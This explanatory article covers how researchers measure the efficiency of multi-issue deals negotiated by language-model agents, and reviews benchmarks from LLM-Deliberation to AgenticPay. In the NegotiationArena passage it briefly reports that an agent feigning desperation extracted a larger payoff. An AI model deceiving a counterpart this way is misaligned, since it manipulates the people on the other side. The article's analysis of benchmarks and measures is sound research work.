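# Efficiency of deals negotiated between language-model agents

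## What makes a negotiated deal efficient, and how is that measured?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions on behalf of a person or firm, called the agent's principal. Researchers have had such agents negotiate purchases, leases, job offers and supply contracts, often with a second agent on the other side. Most of these contracts have several terms to settle, which researchers call issues, such as salary, start date and days of leave in a job offer, or price and delivery time in a purchase. Unlike agents haggling over a single price, agents negotiating several issues can reach a deal that is worse for both principals than some other combination of terms, even if they exchange polite messages and agree within a few rounds.

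Economists call a deal Pareto-efficient when no other available deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. Almost nobody can check this for a real contract, because nobody knows exactly what each side would have given up for each term. Researchers therefore use artificial negotiations, in which they set each party's preferences in advance and can compare the agreed deal with every possible alternative. Psychologists and economists studied human negotiators this way for decades, and researchers now use the same method with language models and face the same disputes about measurement.

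### The standard experiment

The experimenter starts with a list of issues and a few options for each. Each agent receives a point table, hidden from the other agent, that lists what each option is worth to its principal. It also receives a reservation value, the lowest total at which the principal still prefers a deal to no deal. A package is a complete proposal, with one option chosen for every issue, and its value to a party is usually the sum of that party's points for those options. The agents take turns sending messages and proposing packages until one of them accepts or the rounds run out.

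*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up with five issues and five options for each. The weights in each table sum to 100, and the reservation value is 30 percent of the most a side could get. On its turn, an agent returns a message, a full package, and a decision on whether to accept the other side's last package. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses much the same form for larger groups. One agent's prompt lists five issues with four options each. The best option is worth 44 points on one issue, 26 on another, and 10 on each of the remaining three. The prompt also sets a minimum total, a limit on rounds, and the rule that the first package to pass ends the negotiation. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from MBA negotiation courses, leaves more room for talk. Two negotiators exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds,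 and software converts the final contract into payoffs.

Proposing whole packages matters because an agent that settles one issue at a time can no longer trade concessions on an issue once it is closed. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2024) found that beneficial agreements in laboratory bargaining between people depended critically on being allowed to make deals on bundles of issues.

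Summing points over issues is a simplification because it assumes, for example, that an early start date is worth the same whatever the salary. When the value of one term depends on another, the efficient packages become hard to compute. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) addresses this problem. With additive tables and a handful of issues, the computation is trivial. Li and colleagues enumerate all 3,125 possible packages in each scenario and mark the efficient ones before the negotiation starts.

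### Conflict, common interest and trades

An issue is distributive when one party's gain is the other's loss, and compatible when both parties want the same option, whether or not they know it. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, explain the difference with two people sharing a pizza. The number of slices each gets is distributive if both are hungry, and the amount of cheese is compatible if both like cheese.

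Most of the interesting value comes from a third source, trades between issues. Two parties who disagree on every issue may still differ in which issues matter most to them. Each can then concede on an issue it cares less about in return for one it cares more about, a trade known as logrolling. The job negotiation in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) contains all of these elements, with a hiring manager and a candidate bargaining over terms such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date. The paper contrasts this task with buyer–seller price negotiation, which is common in work on language-model bargaining and usually involves a single distributive issue. Price negotiation of that kind cannot show whether agents find joint gains, because they only have to find a price that both sides can accept.

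In an invented example, parties A and B must settle issues X, Y and Z, each of which has three options, and both parties have a reservation value of 15.

| Issue | A's points (first / middle / third option) | B's points (first / middle / third option) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60 / 30 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 20 |
| Y | 20 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 30 / 60 |
| Z | 20 / 10 / 0 | 20 / 10 / 0 |

A cares most about X and B about Y, and they want opposite ends of both. They want the same thing on Z, but neither table alone shows this. The obvious compromise, the middle option on all three issues, gives each side 50 points. It looks fair and is well above both reservation values, so an agent that only wanted an agreement would have no reason to keep negotiating.

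Suppose one agent now says that it would like the first option on Z, and the other replies that it would too. Moving Z from the middle option to the first raises the result to 60/60. Next, A offers B the third option on Y in exchange for the first option on X. A loses 10 points on Y and gains 30 on X, while B loses 10 on X and gains 30 on Y. The result is 80/80, and no package has a higher total. Each party is 30 points, or 60 percent, better off than under the compromise, and neither has out-bargained the other.

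*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes an experiment, with no results reported yet, that creates the same problem with two divisible goods. Each agent values one good twice as much as the other, and the two agents prefer different goods. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300 points in total, while giving each agent all of the good it prefers yields 400. The design is based on the expectation that agents will drift to the even split.

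### What each measure records

The joint value of a package is the sum of its values to all parties. The table below gives the scores of five packages from the example on measures that recur in this literature. Options appear in the order X, Y, Z.

| Package | Points A/B | Joint value | Joint-value share | Pareto-efficient? | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle, middle, middle | 50/50 | 100 | 62.5% | no | 1,225 |
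| middle, middle, first | 60/60 | 120 | 75% | no | 2,025 |
| first, third, middle | 70/70 | 140 | 87.5% | no | 3,025 |
| first, first, first | 100/20 | 120 | 75% | yes | 425 |
| first, third, first | 80/80 | 160 | 100% | yes | 4,225 |

The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, is the easiest figure to collect, but it counts all five rows equally as successes. Evidence from studies of people suggests that it can miss a decline in the quality of deals. *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of human bargaining, with 38,063 negotiations in the analysis of joint gains. Beyond three issues, adding more issues was associated with lower joint gains but no detectable change in the rate of failed negotiations. A high agreement rate can even be a fault, since some deals should not happen. Zhu and colleagues screen models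 with a scenario in which no package gives both sides more than they could get elsewhere, and exclude models that do not reliably walk away.

The frontier rate is a stricter measure: the share of agreements that lie on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of all Pareto-efficient packages. In the example, the frontier has five packages, worth 100/20, 90/50, 80/80, 50/90 and 20/100. The package worth 100/20 is on the frontier because every alternative that is better for B is worse for A. The package worth 60/60 has the same joint value of 120 but is not on the frontier, because 80/80 is better for both parties.

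The measure's main weakness is that its verdict is all or nothing. The 70/70 package misses the frontier by one step on Z, yet it fails just as the worst acceptable package, worth 20/20, does. The frontier rate also doesn't reflect how lopsided a deal is. At 100/20, B's principal gains only 5 points over no deal. If B's reservation value were 25, that package would still be on the frontier, but B's agent would be wrong to sign it.

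Joint-value share, the joint value achieved divided by the highest that any package could give, shows how far a deal falls short of the maximum. It separates 70/70 from 50/50, and it is probably the most useful single number for measuring how much value a failure lost. But it gives 75 percent to both 60/60 and 100/20, so it cannot distinguish a deal that both parties could improve from one that A has good reason to defend. It also hides the cause of a loss. The agents can reach 60/60 by agreeing on Z but missing the trade between X and Y, which is a failure of bargaining. They can also reach it by making the trade but choosing the third option on Z, which neither wants, because they failed to notice that both prefer the same option. Li and colleagues distinguish these cases by recording separately whether the deal captured the compatible issue.

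An efficiency percentage also depends on the zero point of the scale. Zhu and colleagues subtract each side's walk-away value before dividing, so their figure is the joint gain over no deal as a fraction of the largest possible gain. In the example, this takes 30 points off both the achieved and the maximum joint value, so the same 50/50 compromise scores 54 percent (70 out of 130) instead of 62.5 percent. Percentages from studies with different zero points must be converted before they can be compared.

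The Nash product multiplies the parties' gains over their reservation values. It is named after John Nash, whose theory of bargaining selects the package with the highest product. For 80/80 the product is 65 × 65 = 4,225, and for 100/20 it is 85 × 5 = 425. An improvement for both parties always raises the product, so the highest-scoring package is efficient. But the product depends on both the size of the gains and how evenly they are divided, so the wasteful 60/60 scores almost five times as much as the efficient 100/20. A reader therefore cannot tell from a low average Nash product whether the agents wasted value or divided it unequally.

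### How a price changes the picture

So far the parties could trade only the listed options. Now let B pay A any sum of money, and let one point be worth one dollar to both. If a package is worth *a* to A and *b* to B before payment, then a payment *p* leaves them with

*a* + *p* and *b* − *p*.

The payment cancels out of the sum, which stays at *a* + *b*. It moves value between the parties and creates none.

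With a freely adjustable price, a two-party deal is efficient only if it reaches the joint maximum. Take the 100/20 package, which was efficient without payments. The parties could instead choose the 80/80 package and have B pay A 30 dollars, which leaves both better off at 110/50, so 100/20 is no longer efficient. The same is true of every package with a joint value below 160, because the parties can switch to the best package and use the payment to share the gain. The frontier therefore changes from five separate points to a straight line along which the two values add up to 160.

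*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of this kind in AgenticPay, a benchmark of simulated purchases, taxi rides, food orders and apartment rentals. The price is subtracted from the buyer's utility and added to the seller's. It is therefore harder for a deal to be on the frontier in AgenticPay's two-party tasks than in the point tables of Li and colleagues. In a point-table experiment, a deal that gives one side its favourite option on every issue is on the frontier, provided that no other package gives that side as much. With a transferable price, such a deal is on the frontier only if those options also maximise the two sides' combined utility.

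The argument requires a payment that can be set at any amount and that both sides value equally. A salary with five permitted levels, worth more points to the candidate than to the employer, meets neither condition, so it is just another issue in the table. The parties may also lack cash. *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) describes two siblings who inherit two objects and both prefer the same one. If neither has money to compensate the other, they cannot reach the efficient and equal solution that a transfer would allow.

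### Why reported rates are hard to compare

Many studies also count deals that come close to the frontier as efficient. Liu and colleagues include deals within 0.05 of it, on a scale where the maximum joint surplus is 1. How many more deals such a margin admits depends on the task. In the X/Y/Z example, 21 of the 27 possible packages clear both reservation values, and five of those 21 are on the frontier. If an experimenter also accepts any package that no alternative improves by more than 10 points for both parties, three more qualify, and the count rises to eight of 21. All three set Z, the only issue on which the parties agree, to the middle option instead of the one they both prefer.

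The number of packages matters even more. An agent that picked at random among the 21 acceptable packages in the example would reach the frontier 24 percent of the time. In the scenarios of Li and colleagues, which have 3,125 packages, a random acceptable package is efficient 1.1 percent of the time. A frontier rate of 10 percent would therefore be worse than chance in the small task and about nine times chance in the large one. More issues and options also give agents more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough to miss the frontier. Readers can learn little about the agents from a frontier rate reported without the size of the task or a chance baseline.

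The other large source of disagreement between figures is how they treat failed negotiations. An average over agreements measures how good the deals were, while an average over all negotiations, with failures counted as zero, measures what a principal could expect from using the agent. The two differ widely in AgenticPay. InternVL3-38B, an openly available model, averages 0.57 of the maximum joint surplus across its agreements, but only 0.29 when failed and invalid deals count as zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best performer there, the figures are 0.67 and 0.54. Running out of rounds explains little of this gap, since it happened in 8.2 percent of InternVL3-38B's negotiations and 0.6 percent of Gemini's. Most of the gap presumably comes from contracts that left one side worse off than no deal, which a simple count of agreements would have recorded as successes.

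Davidson and colleagues report payoffs both with and without failed negotiations, which lets a reader separate reluctance to agree from poor agreements. In their games, both parties get zero if they fail to settle even one issue. Zhu and colleagues instead give each party its outside option, which amounts to zero gain. In the X/Y/Z example, a failed negotiation would count as 0 points out of 160 under the first rule and 30 under the second. Tripp and Sondak (1992), in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*, had already examined impasse rates and Pareto efficiency as outcome measures in research on human negotiation.

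### Adding up points across people

Calling 80/80 the best package in the example means adding A's points to B's, which assumes that a point is worth the same to both. The experimenter stipulates this, typically by scaling the tables to a common total, and it doesn't follow from anything about the parties themselves.

Multiplying every number in A's table by four, along with A's reservation value, leaves A's preferences unchanged and gives A's agent no reason to bargain differently. But the package formerly worth 100/20 is now worth 400/20, a joint value of 420, and the one formerly worth 80/80 is now worth 320/80, a joint value of 400. The joint maximum has moved to the package that gives A everything it asked for. The frontier still consists of the same five packages, because the test for efficiency compares each party's value for a package only with that party's values for other packages.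 The package with the highest Nash product also stays the same, because multiplying A's gains by four multiplies every product by four.

Measuring payoffs in money provides a common unit and makes their sum less arbitrary, but not the judgment that the parties should pursue a larger sum. If an agent representing only A negotiates a 100/20 deal, it has achieved the best possible result for its principal, yet the deal's joint-value share is a quarter below the maximum. Theorists had already rejected joint profit as a general-purpose measure because of this defect. Clyman (1995) argued in *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations* that every measure of joint performance shares it, because in some negotiations the measure treats a particular division as ideal and so rewards negotiators for acting against their own interest.

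People do not always choose the deal with the largest total, nor do they always split equally. Galeotti and colleagues had 112 participants bargain in pairs over small sets of contracts, each of which fixed a payment to both people. An equal contract can be efficient without having the highest total. For example, 40/40 is efficient when the only alternative is 30/80, but inefficient when the alternative is 50/80, which pays both people more. Pairs strongly tended to avoid inefficient equal contracts. When the equal contract was efficient but had a lower total than the alternatives, many pairs still chose an unequal one, including more than half of pairs in some situations.

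Galeotti and colleagues measure efficiency in money, but they caution that a person who cares what the other party earns may rank the contracts differently. This also applies to point tables. A manager who wants a new employee to arrive content, for example, could prefer 80/80 to 100/20. If the point table leaves out that wish, the experiment will score the manager's agent against preferences the manager does not have.

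## What did the first benchmarks, of 2023 and 2024, find?

The first benchmarks for negotiation between language-model agents, which appeared in 2023 and 2024, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models that newer ones have since surpassed. Their scores are out of date, but the problems in their design are still instructive. Most of the benchmarks rewarded agents for closing a deal, and later work found that agents could score well on the most elaborate one with very little negotiation.

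### Closing a deal among six parties

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) adapted a role-play exercise for negotiation students into a benchmark often called LLM-Deliberation. Six parties bargain over a construction project. One proposes the project and would run it, another provides the budget, and the others include groups that would benefit, groups that want environmental limits and groups that stand to lose. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible packages. Each party has a secret point table with a maximum of 100 and a minimum acceptable score, its reservation value.

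The agents take 24 turns in all. On each turn, one agent supports an earlier package or suggests a new one. The proposer then names a final package. The negotiation succeeds if this package meets the minimum scores of at least five of the six parties, including the proposer and the budget holder. In the standard game, 55 of the 720 packages meet this condition, and 12 meet the minimum scores of all six.

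The main result is therefore an agreement rate. Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated a "collective score", the average of the six parties' points (the joint value divided by six). They used it to track how proposals changed over the rounds but did not convert it into a joint-value share.

Before speaking, each agent used a private scratchpad to score the packages already proposed, infer what the other parties wanted, generate candidate packages, select one and write a plan for its next turn. GPT-4 did best with only some of these steps. It succeeded in 15 percent of games with all of them, and in 81 percent when the experimenters removed the scoring of earlier packages and the generation of candidates. Generating candidates had led GPT-4 to favour packages that scored well for itself. Success fell from 81 to 60 percent when they also removed the step of inferring the others' preferences.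 GPT-3.5 needed more guidance. It succeeded in no games without the steps and in 20 percent with all of them.

| Model | At least five parties satisfied | All six satisfied | Proposals below the agent's own minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76% | 19% | 11% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 17% | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 21% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 10% | 16% |
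| Gemini Pro | 45% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 8% | 19% |

These rates come from about 20 games per model, so the standard error on a rate near 80 percent is about nine percentage points. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B could easily be due to chance.

The difference between the two success columns matters more for efficiency, because a package that satisfies only five parties leaves the sixth below its reservation value. GPT-4 produced such an outcome in 48 percent of its games, and the benchmark counted all of them as successes. All of Gemini Pro's successes were of this kind.

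### Success without negotiation

In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), García, Hájková and colleagues tested whether the agents needed to talk to each other. They gave the proposer the public description of the game, its own point table and the opening package, then had it choose a final package without hearing from the other agents. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 90 percent of these games with one call to the model, compared with 80 percent when six agents negotiated. Qwen 2.5 32B, an openly available model, also found an acceptable package alone, although it succeeded in only 60 percent of full negotiations. The samples were small, with ten negotiations per model, but the results give no sign that conversation helped.

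One reason is that an agent can infer much about the parties' preferences from the public description. The text on ecological impact mentions that the Environmental League fears for the local dolphins and sea lions, and the text on compensation explains that other cities are asking for money. Abdelnabi and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could guess 61 percent of the parties' preferred options before any negotiation, compared with 42 percent for GPT-3.5. The other reason is that the five other agents never vote. Software counts a party as accepting whenever the final package reaches that party's minimum score, so those agents can affect the result only by influencing the proposer.

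García and colleagues also computed the Pareto frontier. By their count, 77 packages in the standard game are acceptable and 62 of these are on the frontier, so a proposer choosing at random among acceptable packages would land on it 81 percent of the time. The frontier rate is therefore not very informative in this game. It is high because the six parties want different things, so almost any change to a package makes someone worse off. Judged on points alone, without the rule about failed negotiations, 705 of the 720 packages are efficient.

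Their conclusion that agents have no collective reason to keep improving a package once it is acceptable goes too far, because acceptable packages vary considerably in joint value. In their own figures for the standard game, the average score per party ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 across the acceptable packages, with a mean of 60.5. The average acceptable package thus delivers 87 percent of the joint value of the best one, and the worst delivers 74 percent. Some party would usually lose points in a move to a higher total. But in one of the benchmark's other games, only 34 of the 89 acceptable packages are on the frontier, so the rest could be improved without any party losing points.

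### Comparing models

A second reproduction focused on whether the benchmark can rank models. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran 14 models on the standard game. Two of the larger open models, both trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, left little room for higher scores. They satisfied at least five parties in 90 and 95 percent of games, respectively, and all six in 65 and 55 percent. Both reproductions confirmed that larger models generally do better than smaller ones, which often failed for reasons unrelated to bargaining, such as leaving out the tags that mark a proposal.

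Finer comparisons did not replicate consistently. García and colleagues found that the scratchpad steps that had suited GPT-4 also gave GPT-4o mini its best result, 80 percent. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues got 55 percent from the same model with the same steps. The difference could come from the prompts, which each team had to reconstruct because the originals were not available, or from chance, since the teams ran only 10 and 20 games.

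Carrasco Pollo and colleagues then ran all 16 combinations of four optional steps. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5 to 65 percent and was highest with all four steps switched off, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80 and 95 percent. Tuning the prompt on one model and then using it for the others can therefore change the gaps between their scores, and perhaps their ranking.

The models' ranking also changed from game to game. Mistral-Small scored 80 percent on the standard game and GPT-4o mini scored 55. On another game, Mistral-Small never succeeded and GPT-4o mini again scored 55. Qwen2.5-72B outscored both on those two games but got only 30 percent on a third, behind Mistral-Small. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't support objective comparisons of negotiating skill, and the results support this conclusion for any two models that are reasonably close.

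A simple rule that involves no communication between agents provides a baseline for GPT-4's negotiations. Each agent in turn takes the current package and changes one issue after another, in random order, to its own favourite option until the package reaches that agent's minimum score. In the standard game, the rule satisfied at least five parties in 63 percent of runs, compared with 81 percent for GPT-4. But the rule was better at reaching deals that left nobody worse off. It satisfied all six parties in 47 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for GPT-4, and in another game it did so in 70 percent, compared with 10 percent.

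Details of the code also affect the figures. The original program lowered the proposer's minimum by ten points in all games, although the instructions offered those points only as a bonus for unanimity. It also used the proposer's last valid package when the final one was unreadable, which raised the success rates. Studies also disagree on the number of acceptable packages. García and colleagues counted 77 and attribute the difference from the original 55 to a bug they found, but Carrasco Pollo and colleagues again counted 55.

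The effect of greedy parties replicated only in part. In the greedy variants, the experimenters told some agents to maximise their own score while still aiming for an agreement. The table gives the share of games in which at least five parties were satisfied. The GPT-4 column comes from the original experiments.

| Greedy parties | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81% | 55% | 85% |
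| one party that wants limits on the project | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| the proposer | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| two parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| all six | 26% | 50% | 15% |

A greedy proposer lowered the success rate for all three models, as expected, since the proposer names the final package. Making a different party greedy lowered the rate for GPT-4 but raised it for both newer models. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other agents may have made concessions earlier against a tough opponent. The effect on individual scores was more consistent, as the greedy agent proposed to keep more points for itself in both studies. Greed can thus shift value towards one party without reducing the number of agreements, and the agreement rate doesn't measure that shift.

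### Mutual gains between two agents

Lost value is easier to detect in two-party games. Davidson and colleagues gave pairs of agents one or two issues and up to ten rounds, and measured payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same model plays both sides, the average payoff is half the joint value, so the study measured how much value the agents created, though it did not compute a frontier. An even split of a distributive issue gives each side 0.5. An average above 0.5 has to come from a compatible issue or from a trade between issues that the agents weight differently, and these cooperative gains were the hardest part of the test.

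A single compatible issue should be the easiest case, because the agents only have to find out that they agree. GPT-4 averaged a payoff of 0.99 out of a possible 1 in the games where it reached agreement with a copy of itself. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.78 and Claude 2 only 0.61, so Claude 2 gave up almost two fifths of the available value. But Claude 2 reached agreement more often, in 75 percent of these games compared with 58 percent for GPT-4. If failed games count as zero, GPT-4's average payoff drops to 0.57, barely above GPT-3.5's 0.54.

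The models did worse at trading between issues. When agents negotiated over two distributive issues that they weighted differently, average payoffs in agreements were between 0.45 and 0.56 for all six models, little or no better than splitting each issue evenly. Such trades can be worth much more, as the trade between X and Y was in the earlier example. GPT-4 reached agreement with its copy in just 5 percent of the games that called for such a trade, so its average comes from very few agreements.

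Self-play results were a poor guide to how models did against other models. On a single compatible issue, GPT-4's payoff in agreements fell from 0.99 in self-play to 0.87 against other models, while Claude 2's rose from 0.61 to 0.78. In two-issue games with room for cooperation, GPT-4 had the highest average payoff in agreements, 0.62, but the lowest agreement rate, 33 percent. Davidson and colleagues judged GPT-3.5 the strongest negotiator overall. With failed games counted as zero, it had the highest payoff in three of the four groups of games, all but the two-issue games without room for cooperation.

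The study also shows how much an agreement rate depends on what counts as an agreement. To qualify for the main experiments, a model had to reach just one agreement in ten attempts at a single-issue game, and the Llama 2 models failed to do so. In LLM-Deliberation, Llama 2 70B succeeded in 76 percent of games with six parties and five issues. Davidson and colleagues counted an agreement only if both agents' accounts of the terms matched, whereas LLM-Deliberation counted a game as a success if one agent made a single acceptable proposal.

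NegotiationArena, a platform that Bianchi and colleagues published in 2024, had agents divide a sum of money, trade resources and haggle over a price. Its best-known finding is about how one side gets more. An agent that pretended to be desperate raised its own payoff by 20 percent against GPT-4. Only the trading game could have shown whether agents find joint gains, and only if they valued the resources differently.

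Personality had similarly mixed effects on agreement and value. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to act as ten characters, each high or low on one of psychology's "Big Five" personality traits. The characters played 1,000 games in which they split 100 dollars, and 500 in which they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One side valued these at 1, 2 and 3 dollars apiece and the other at 3, 2 and 1. If the two sides did not agree within six rounds, neither received anything.

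The highest possible total in the second game is 80 dollars. The two sides get 60 dollars between them if each takes all of the item it values most, and the bananas add 20 however they are divided. Splitting everything evenly yields 60 dollars in total, or 75 percent of the maximum.

Agents agreed in 64.3 percent of the single-issue games and 89.0 percent of the multi-issue ones. Characters low in agreeableness earned the most from the 100 dollars when they reached a deal, but they often failed to reach one. Against highly agreeable opponents, they took 67 dollars when they made the first offer and 59 when they made the second. With three kinds of item, this advantage largely disappeared, because an agent could gain by letting the other side have the items that side valued most.

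The highly agreeable characters came close to the frontier in their best deals, while the disagreeable ones got similar payoffs across deals that gave their opponents very different amounts. Noh and Chang read this from a plot and do not report a frontier rate. The line they call the frontier contains only the packages with the highest combined payoff, so it leaves out other Pareto-efficient deals. One of these is the outcome they derive for two perfectly rational players, in which one side gets 59 dollars and the other gets a single crepe worth 3 dollars. Its combined payoff is 78 percent of the maximum.

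The largest losses in the data came from rejected final offers. Of 130 multi-issue games that reached the last round, only 66 ended in a deal. In the other 64, an agent rejected a final offer, leaving both sides with nothing. Each prompt also stated both sides' valuations, an advantage that most agents negotiating on someone's behalf would lack.

### Which skills were weak?

To trade well, an agent has to keep track of what it values, work out what the other side values and make offers that take both into account. Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, tested these skills separately, with 35 tasks based on transcripts of people negotiating. The models did not negotiate deals themselves, so the study did not measure agreement or efficiency.

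GPT-4 was fairly good at inferring its partner's priorities. In dialogues where two campers divide food, water and firewood, it identified the partner's top priority 79 percent of the time and the lowest priority 75 percent of the time. Smaller open models mostly did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Longer dialogues helped the models infer the partner's priorities but made them worse at recalling their own, which appeared only at the start of the prompt.

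The models did arithmetic surprisingly poorly when they answered directly. GPT-4 correctly calculated a camper's total points from the finished dialogue in only 8 percent of cases. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the arithmetic tasks to nearly 100 percent.

Using the information was harder for the models. Five expert annotators rated suggested replies from 1 to 5 for how well they served the negotiator's goal. In a simpler task about dividing books, hats and balls, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.04 and the original human replies 4.39, a statistically significant difference. On the campsite dialogues the averages were 3.24 and 3.38, which was not a significant difference in a sample of 50. The other models scored clearly lower than people on both tasks. In one campsite dialogue, the partner said it was good at making fires and could give up all the wood, but the models'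 counter-offers did not use this. Models also tended to accept unfair offers, and Kwon and colleagues had difficulty correcting this by changing the prompts.

### What the early scores left open

To measure how often agents miss mutual gains, an experiment has to hide each side's preferences, leave room for trades, and compare every agreed package with the alternatives. None of the early benchmarks did all three. LLM-Deliberation hid the point tables but rewarded any package above the required minimums, in a game where most acceptable packages were efficient anyway. Davidson and colleagues hid the preferences and measured the value created, but one cannot tell from average payoffs how many agreements both sides could have improved. Noh and Chang had an efficient frontier to compare agreements with, but disclosed the preferences.

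Davidson and colleagues found low payoffs on compatible issues, which is the clearest evidence from this period that agents agreed on wasteful deals. Their results come from 2023 models that had one or two issues to settle. García and colleagues recommended that future benchmarks have a smaller Pareto frontier, leave room for joint improvement among the acceptable packages, and have agents cast their own votes.

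## How often do recent agents reach efficient deals?

Agents tested in 2026 usually closed a deal, but estimates of how much value those deals created differ widely. In AgenticPay, a benchmark from Liu and colleagues, agreements delivered 57 to 67 percent of the highest possible joint value, depending on the model. In a supply-chain experiment, agents captured 95 percent. In a third study, agents writing contracts in ordinary prose agreed on efficient terms in predictable conditions but often failed to when costs and deliveries were uncertain. Most of this spread seems to come from differences in the tasks and measures rather than the models.

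### Contracts with hidden priorities

AgenticPay has 160 tasks, five for each combination of four business settings and eight market structures. The simplest structure has one buyer, one seller and one product, and the largest has several of each. Liu and colleagues built the tasks from real listings, including Amazon products, New York taxi trips, restaurant menus and Airbnb apartments. Besides the price, the agents settle terms such as delivery speed, return policy or lease length. Each agent sees the product's picture and description and every permitted option, but not the other side's price limit or how much that side cares about each term. Every message must include a complete contract, and a deal closes when both sides submit the same one.

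The utility formula is additive and in money. A contract with price *p* is worth

*V* − *p* + *B* to the buyer and *p* − *C* + *S* to the seller.

*V* is the most the buyer would pay for the product alone, and *C* is the least the seller would accept for it. *B* and *S* are the values the other terms add for the buyer and seller, and either can be negative. The joint value is *V* − *C* + *B* + *S*, so only the other terms can raise it. A term with a numerical scale, such as lease length, adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit for each side. Joint value therefore changes at a constant rate along the scale and is highest at one end, so a compromise in the middle loses value unless one side's gain per unit equals the other's loss.

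In an invented apartment rental, with all values in dollars a month, the tenant would pay up to 1,500 for the bare apartment and the landlord would accept as little as 1,200. The lease can run from 6 to 24 months, and each month of its length is worth 10 to the landlord and costs the tenant 4 in lost flexibility, so it adds 6 to the joint value. Including utilities is worth 90 to the tenant and costs the landlord 60, so it adds 30. The best contract is a 24-month lease with utilities, with a joint value of 300 + 144 + 30 = 474. A 15-month lease without utilities has a joint value of 390, or 82 percent of the maximum. Adding utilities raises this to 89 percent, which is still outside the benchmark's tolerance of 0.05.

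The models had time to negotiate better terms, but they rarely used all 20 available rounds and stopped after 3.2 to 6.6 on average, depending on the model. Counting deals within the tolerance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier most often, in 21.2 percent of its agreements, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5 percent.

At most 8.9 percent of any model's agreements were both near the frontier and fairly even. Claude's rate was 8.5 percent and GPT-5.4's was 8.1 percent. An agreement counts as fairly even if the product of the two sides' gains, each expressed as a fraction of the maximum joint value, is at least 0.20. This test is lenient, since an equal split of the maximum gives 0.25 and a 72/28 split still passes.

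Liu and colleagues describe inefficiency and unequal division as two independent failures, but inefficiency is the bigger obstacle. If Claude had divided every near-frontier deal evenly, its rate of deals that were both near-frontier and even would have risen only to 21.2 percent. The near-frontier deals were not unusually lopsided. About 40 percent of Claude's and 56 percent of GPT-5.4's passed the evenness test, and a division picked at random along the frontier would pass about 45 percent of the time.

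### What the overall score rewards

AgenticPay ranks models by a "GlobalScore" with a maximum of 100. A valid deal in round *t* scores

0.99^(*t* − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4 *r*_b *r*_s),

where *r*_b and *r*_s are the buyer's and seller's gains, each divided by the maximum joint value. Each extra round costs about one percent of the score. A negotiation that fails, or that leaves either side worse off than no deal, scores −2.6.

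Because *r*_b *r*_s is a Nash product, the score rewards equal splits as well as efficient deals. In the rental example, the wasteful 15-month lease without utilities scores 74 if the parties agree to it in the first round and share its value equally. The best possible contract scores 49 if one side takes 90 percent of the value, and 20 if one side takes everything.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 42.3. At most 24 of those points come from its average Nash product of 0.075, and the other 18 or so come from the fixed 20 points for any valid deal, so the score is not the percentage of available value it achieved. GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and Claude 34.8. Claude had the higher average Nash product but scored lower because it timed out more often and took about two rounds longer.

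The share of negotiations that ended in a valid deal is unclear. Gemini's joint-value share was 0.67 across agreements and 0.54 when failures counted as zero, which implies that 81 percent of its negotiations succeeded. But its score of 42.3, with an average Nash product of 0.075, is possible only if at least 92 percent succeeded. The two results may differ because the averages cover different sets of deals.

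Scores fell when more buyers or sellers joined.

| Model | Change | Two-party tasks | Larger markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-38B | −11.5 | 31.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | −7.7 | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −6.7 | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.6 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Average | −5.7 | 36.4 | 30.7 |

The declines for GPT-5.4 and Claude could be chance, because a model's score on the whole benchmark has a standard deviation of about one point between runs. The other three models' scores fell by much more than that. Gemini's joint-value share, counting failures as zero, also fell from 0.58 to 0.52.

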